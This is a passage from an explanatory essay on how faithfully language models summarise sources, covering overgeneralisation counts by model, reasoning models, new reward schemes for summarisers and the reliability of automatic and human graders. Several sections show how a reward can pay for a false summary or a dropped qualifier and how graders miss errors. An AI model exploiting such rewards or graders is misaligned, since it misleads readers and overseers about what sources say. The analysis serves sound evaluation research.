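| Family | General conclusions in 100 summaries, from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo 34, GPT-4 Turbo 50, ChatGPT-4o 65, ChatGPT-4.5 41 |
| LLaMA | LLaMA 2 70B 51, LLaMA 3.3 70B 89 |
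| Claude | Claude 2 19, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 40 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek 46 |

Newer models mostly generalised more, though ChatGPT-4.5 did not. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet's count of 40 is twice the original number. Asking for accuracy usually made models generalise more. When the prompt told models not to introduce inaccuracies, DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24.

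The researchers also compared 600 summaries of full medical articles by three of the models with summaries by experts at *NEJM Journal Watch*, a medical digest. The odds that a summary drew a general conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported this as "five times more likely", which treats odds as probabilities. If the experts generalised in 30% of their summaries, their odds would be 30 to 70, and the models would generalise in about 68%, a little more than twice as often. The experts were also writing for other experts, and a university press office might generalise more often than they did.

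Many of the changes are mild. The count includes a summary that changed "did not result in" to "does not", and the researchers did not judge whether the evidence justified a broader claim. How misleading a general statement is also depends on the reader. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) reports that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" differently, so a sentence that is harmless shorthand to a cardiologist could mislead a patient.

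Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that human feedback may be a cause, because raters may prefer confident answers that apply widely. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and a comparison of released models cannot isolate the effect of training. The settings also differed. The researchers set the temperature (the degree of randomness) to 0.7 for the older models in the table, but used most of the newer ones through public websites, where the temperature is unknown. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a general conclusion by 76%, without any further training. The two LLaMA models had the same setting, so temperature doesn't explain the increase between them. The models could also have learned from scientists to write general conclusions, since 54% of the study's 200 abstracts contained them.

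### Summaries by reasoning models

*Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) found no sign that reasoning models are particularly unfaithful to their sources, although we would expect them to be if rewards for right answers made models careless about sources. The paper compared GPT-4.1 with three reasoning models, o1, o3 and GPT-5, on eight datasets that included news, conversations, novels and scientific tables. GPT-5 had the highest average scores on two automatic measures of faithfulness, but its summaries resembled the reference summaries less.

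Prompting GPT-4.1 to reason explicitly, for example by drafting a summary and then revising it, often made its summaries more similar to the reference summaries but less faithful to the source. Across the 12 methods in the study, similarity to the references and faithfulness had a correlation of −0.685. Letting a reasoning model reason for longer didn't reliably help either, and sometimes made its summaries less consistent with the source.

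Reasoning models often did worse on unanswerable questions. The results for summaries differ, perhaps because a summariser has the source in front of it. Access to wiki pages made a similar difference in the Minecraft test. But GPT-5 wasn't made by training GPT-4.1 further, so comparing the two can't show that rewards made summaries more faithful.

### New rewards for summaries

Several papers from late 2026 reward a summary for how well another program can use it. In *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026), one model describes a piece of online content and a second decides from the description whether the content breaks a platform's rules. The first model is rewarded when the decision is correct. The researchers considered a reward for faithfulness but left it out because they found that rewarding correct decisions and penalising drift from the starting model kept the summaries faithful.

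That may hold for their data, but rewarding right decisions doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the rules ban both counterfeit and stolen goods, and the summary of an advert for counterfeit watches calls them stolen. The second model still correctly decides to remove the advert, so the false summary earns full reward. Similarly, a mathematical solution with faulty steps can earn full reward if only its final answer is checked.

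*SUMONE* (2026) describes a more demanding test for summaries that an AI agent uses as its memory. Another model tries to rebuild $n$ hidden passages of the agent's history from the summary. A judge then scores how much of each original passage it recovered (recall, $r_i$) and how much of the rebuilt text the original supports (precision, $p_i$). The reward is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i+p_i)-\lambda\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}},$$

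where $|S|$ is the length of the summary, $L_{\max}$ the maximum length and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty for length. Invented claims tend to lower precision, and missing information lowers recall. Even so, dropping a qualifier can pay. With a maximum of 100 tokens and $\lambda=0.5$, cutting a ten-token qualifier saves 0.05. If the qualifier matters to only one passage in 20, and losing it lowers that passage's combined score by 0.5, the average falls by just 0.025. The less faithful summary earns the higher reward. (These values are invented.)

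*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) uses a different reward for summaries of unfinished mathematical reasoning. A summary scores well if a second model continues from it much as it would from the full text. This discourages additions that would change how the second model continues, but it doesn't penalize an invented detail that the model ignores, except for the added length.

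Whatever reward a summariser is trained on, its faithfulness needs a separate check. *MaxIM* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a summariser to update its summary as new text arrives, and has separate language models label each claim in the summary as supported by the source, contradicted by it, or neither. In a further comparison, a grader judges truthfulness and usefulness independently, so a summary's usefulness can't offset an invented claim.

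### How reliable the graders are

Automatic graders often rate faithfulness too highly, as Roit's classifier did. Yuan and Zhang found that language models used as judges also gave higher faithfulness ratings than people did.

Graders may also share the summariser's weaknesses. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) explains that a language model may add a fact learned in training that isn't in the source. A grader trained on similar text may have learned the same fact and fail to flag it. Agreement between the two models is therefore weaker evidence that the summary is faithful than it appears to be, particularly when the added fact is true.

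Tests of graders can make them look better than they are in ordinary use. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) compares automatic detectors on four collections of human-labelled summaries. For one collection, it leaves out summaries labelled "benign" or "questionable" because these cases were ambiguous. This is sensible for measuring performance on clear errors, but people often disagree about errors such as a dropped qualifier.

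*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) calls human evaluation the gold standard, but Roit's three raters were unanimous on only 60% of the summaries. *Averaging Bias* (2026) argues that human judgements of faithfulness are unreliable for individual parts of a summary. It uses a much stricter rule for automatic grading: a sentence passes only if the source supports every factual claim in it, and the grader must reject doubtful cases. This rule should miss fewer errors but will presumably reject some faithful sentences.

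A high rate of faithful sentences can hide a much lower rate of faithful summaries, even when every sentence is judged correctly. Suppose each sentence of a ten-sentence summary has a 95% chance of being faithful, independently of the others. The chance that the whole summary is faithful is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. A developer could truthfully report that 95% of sentences are faithful even though about four summaries in ten contain at least one false or unsupported claim.
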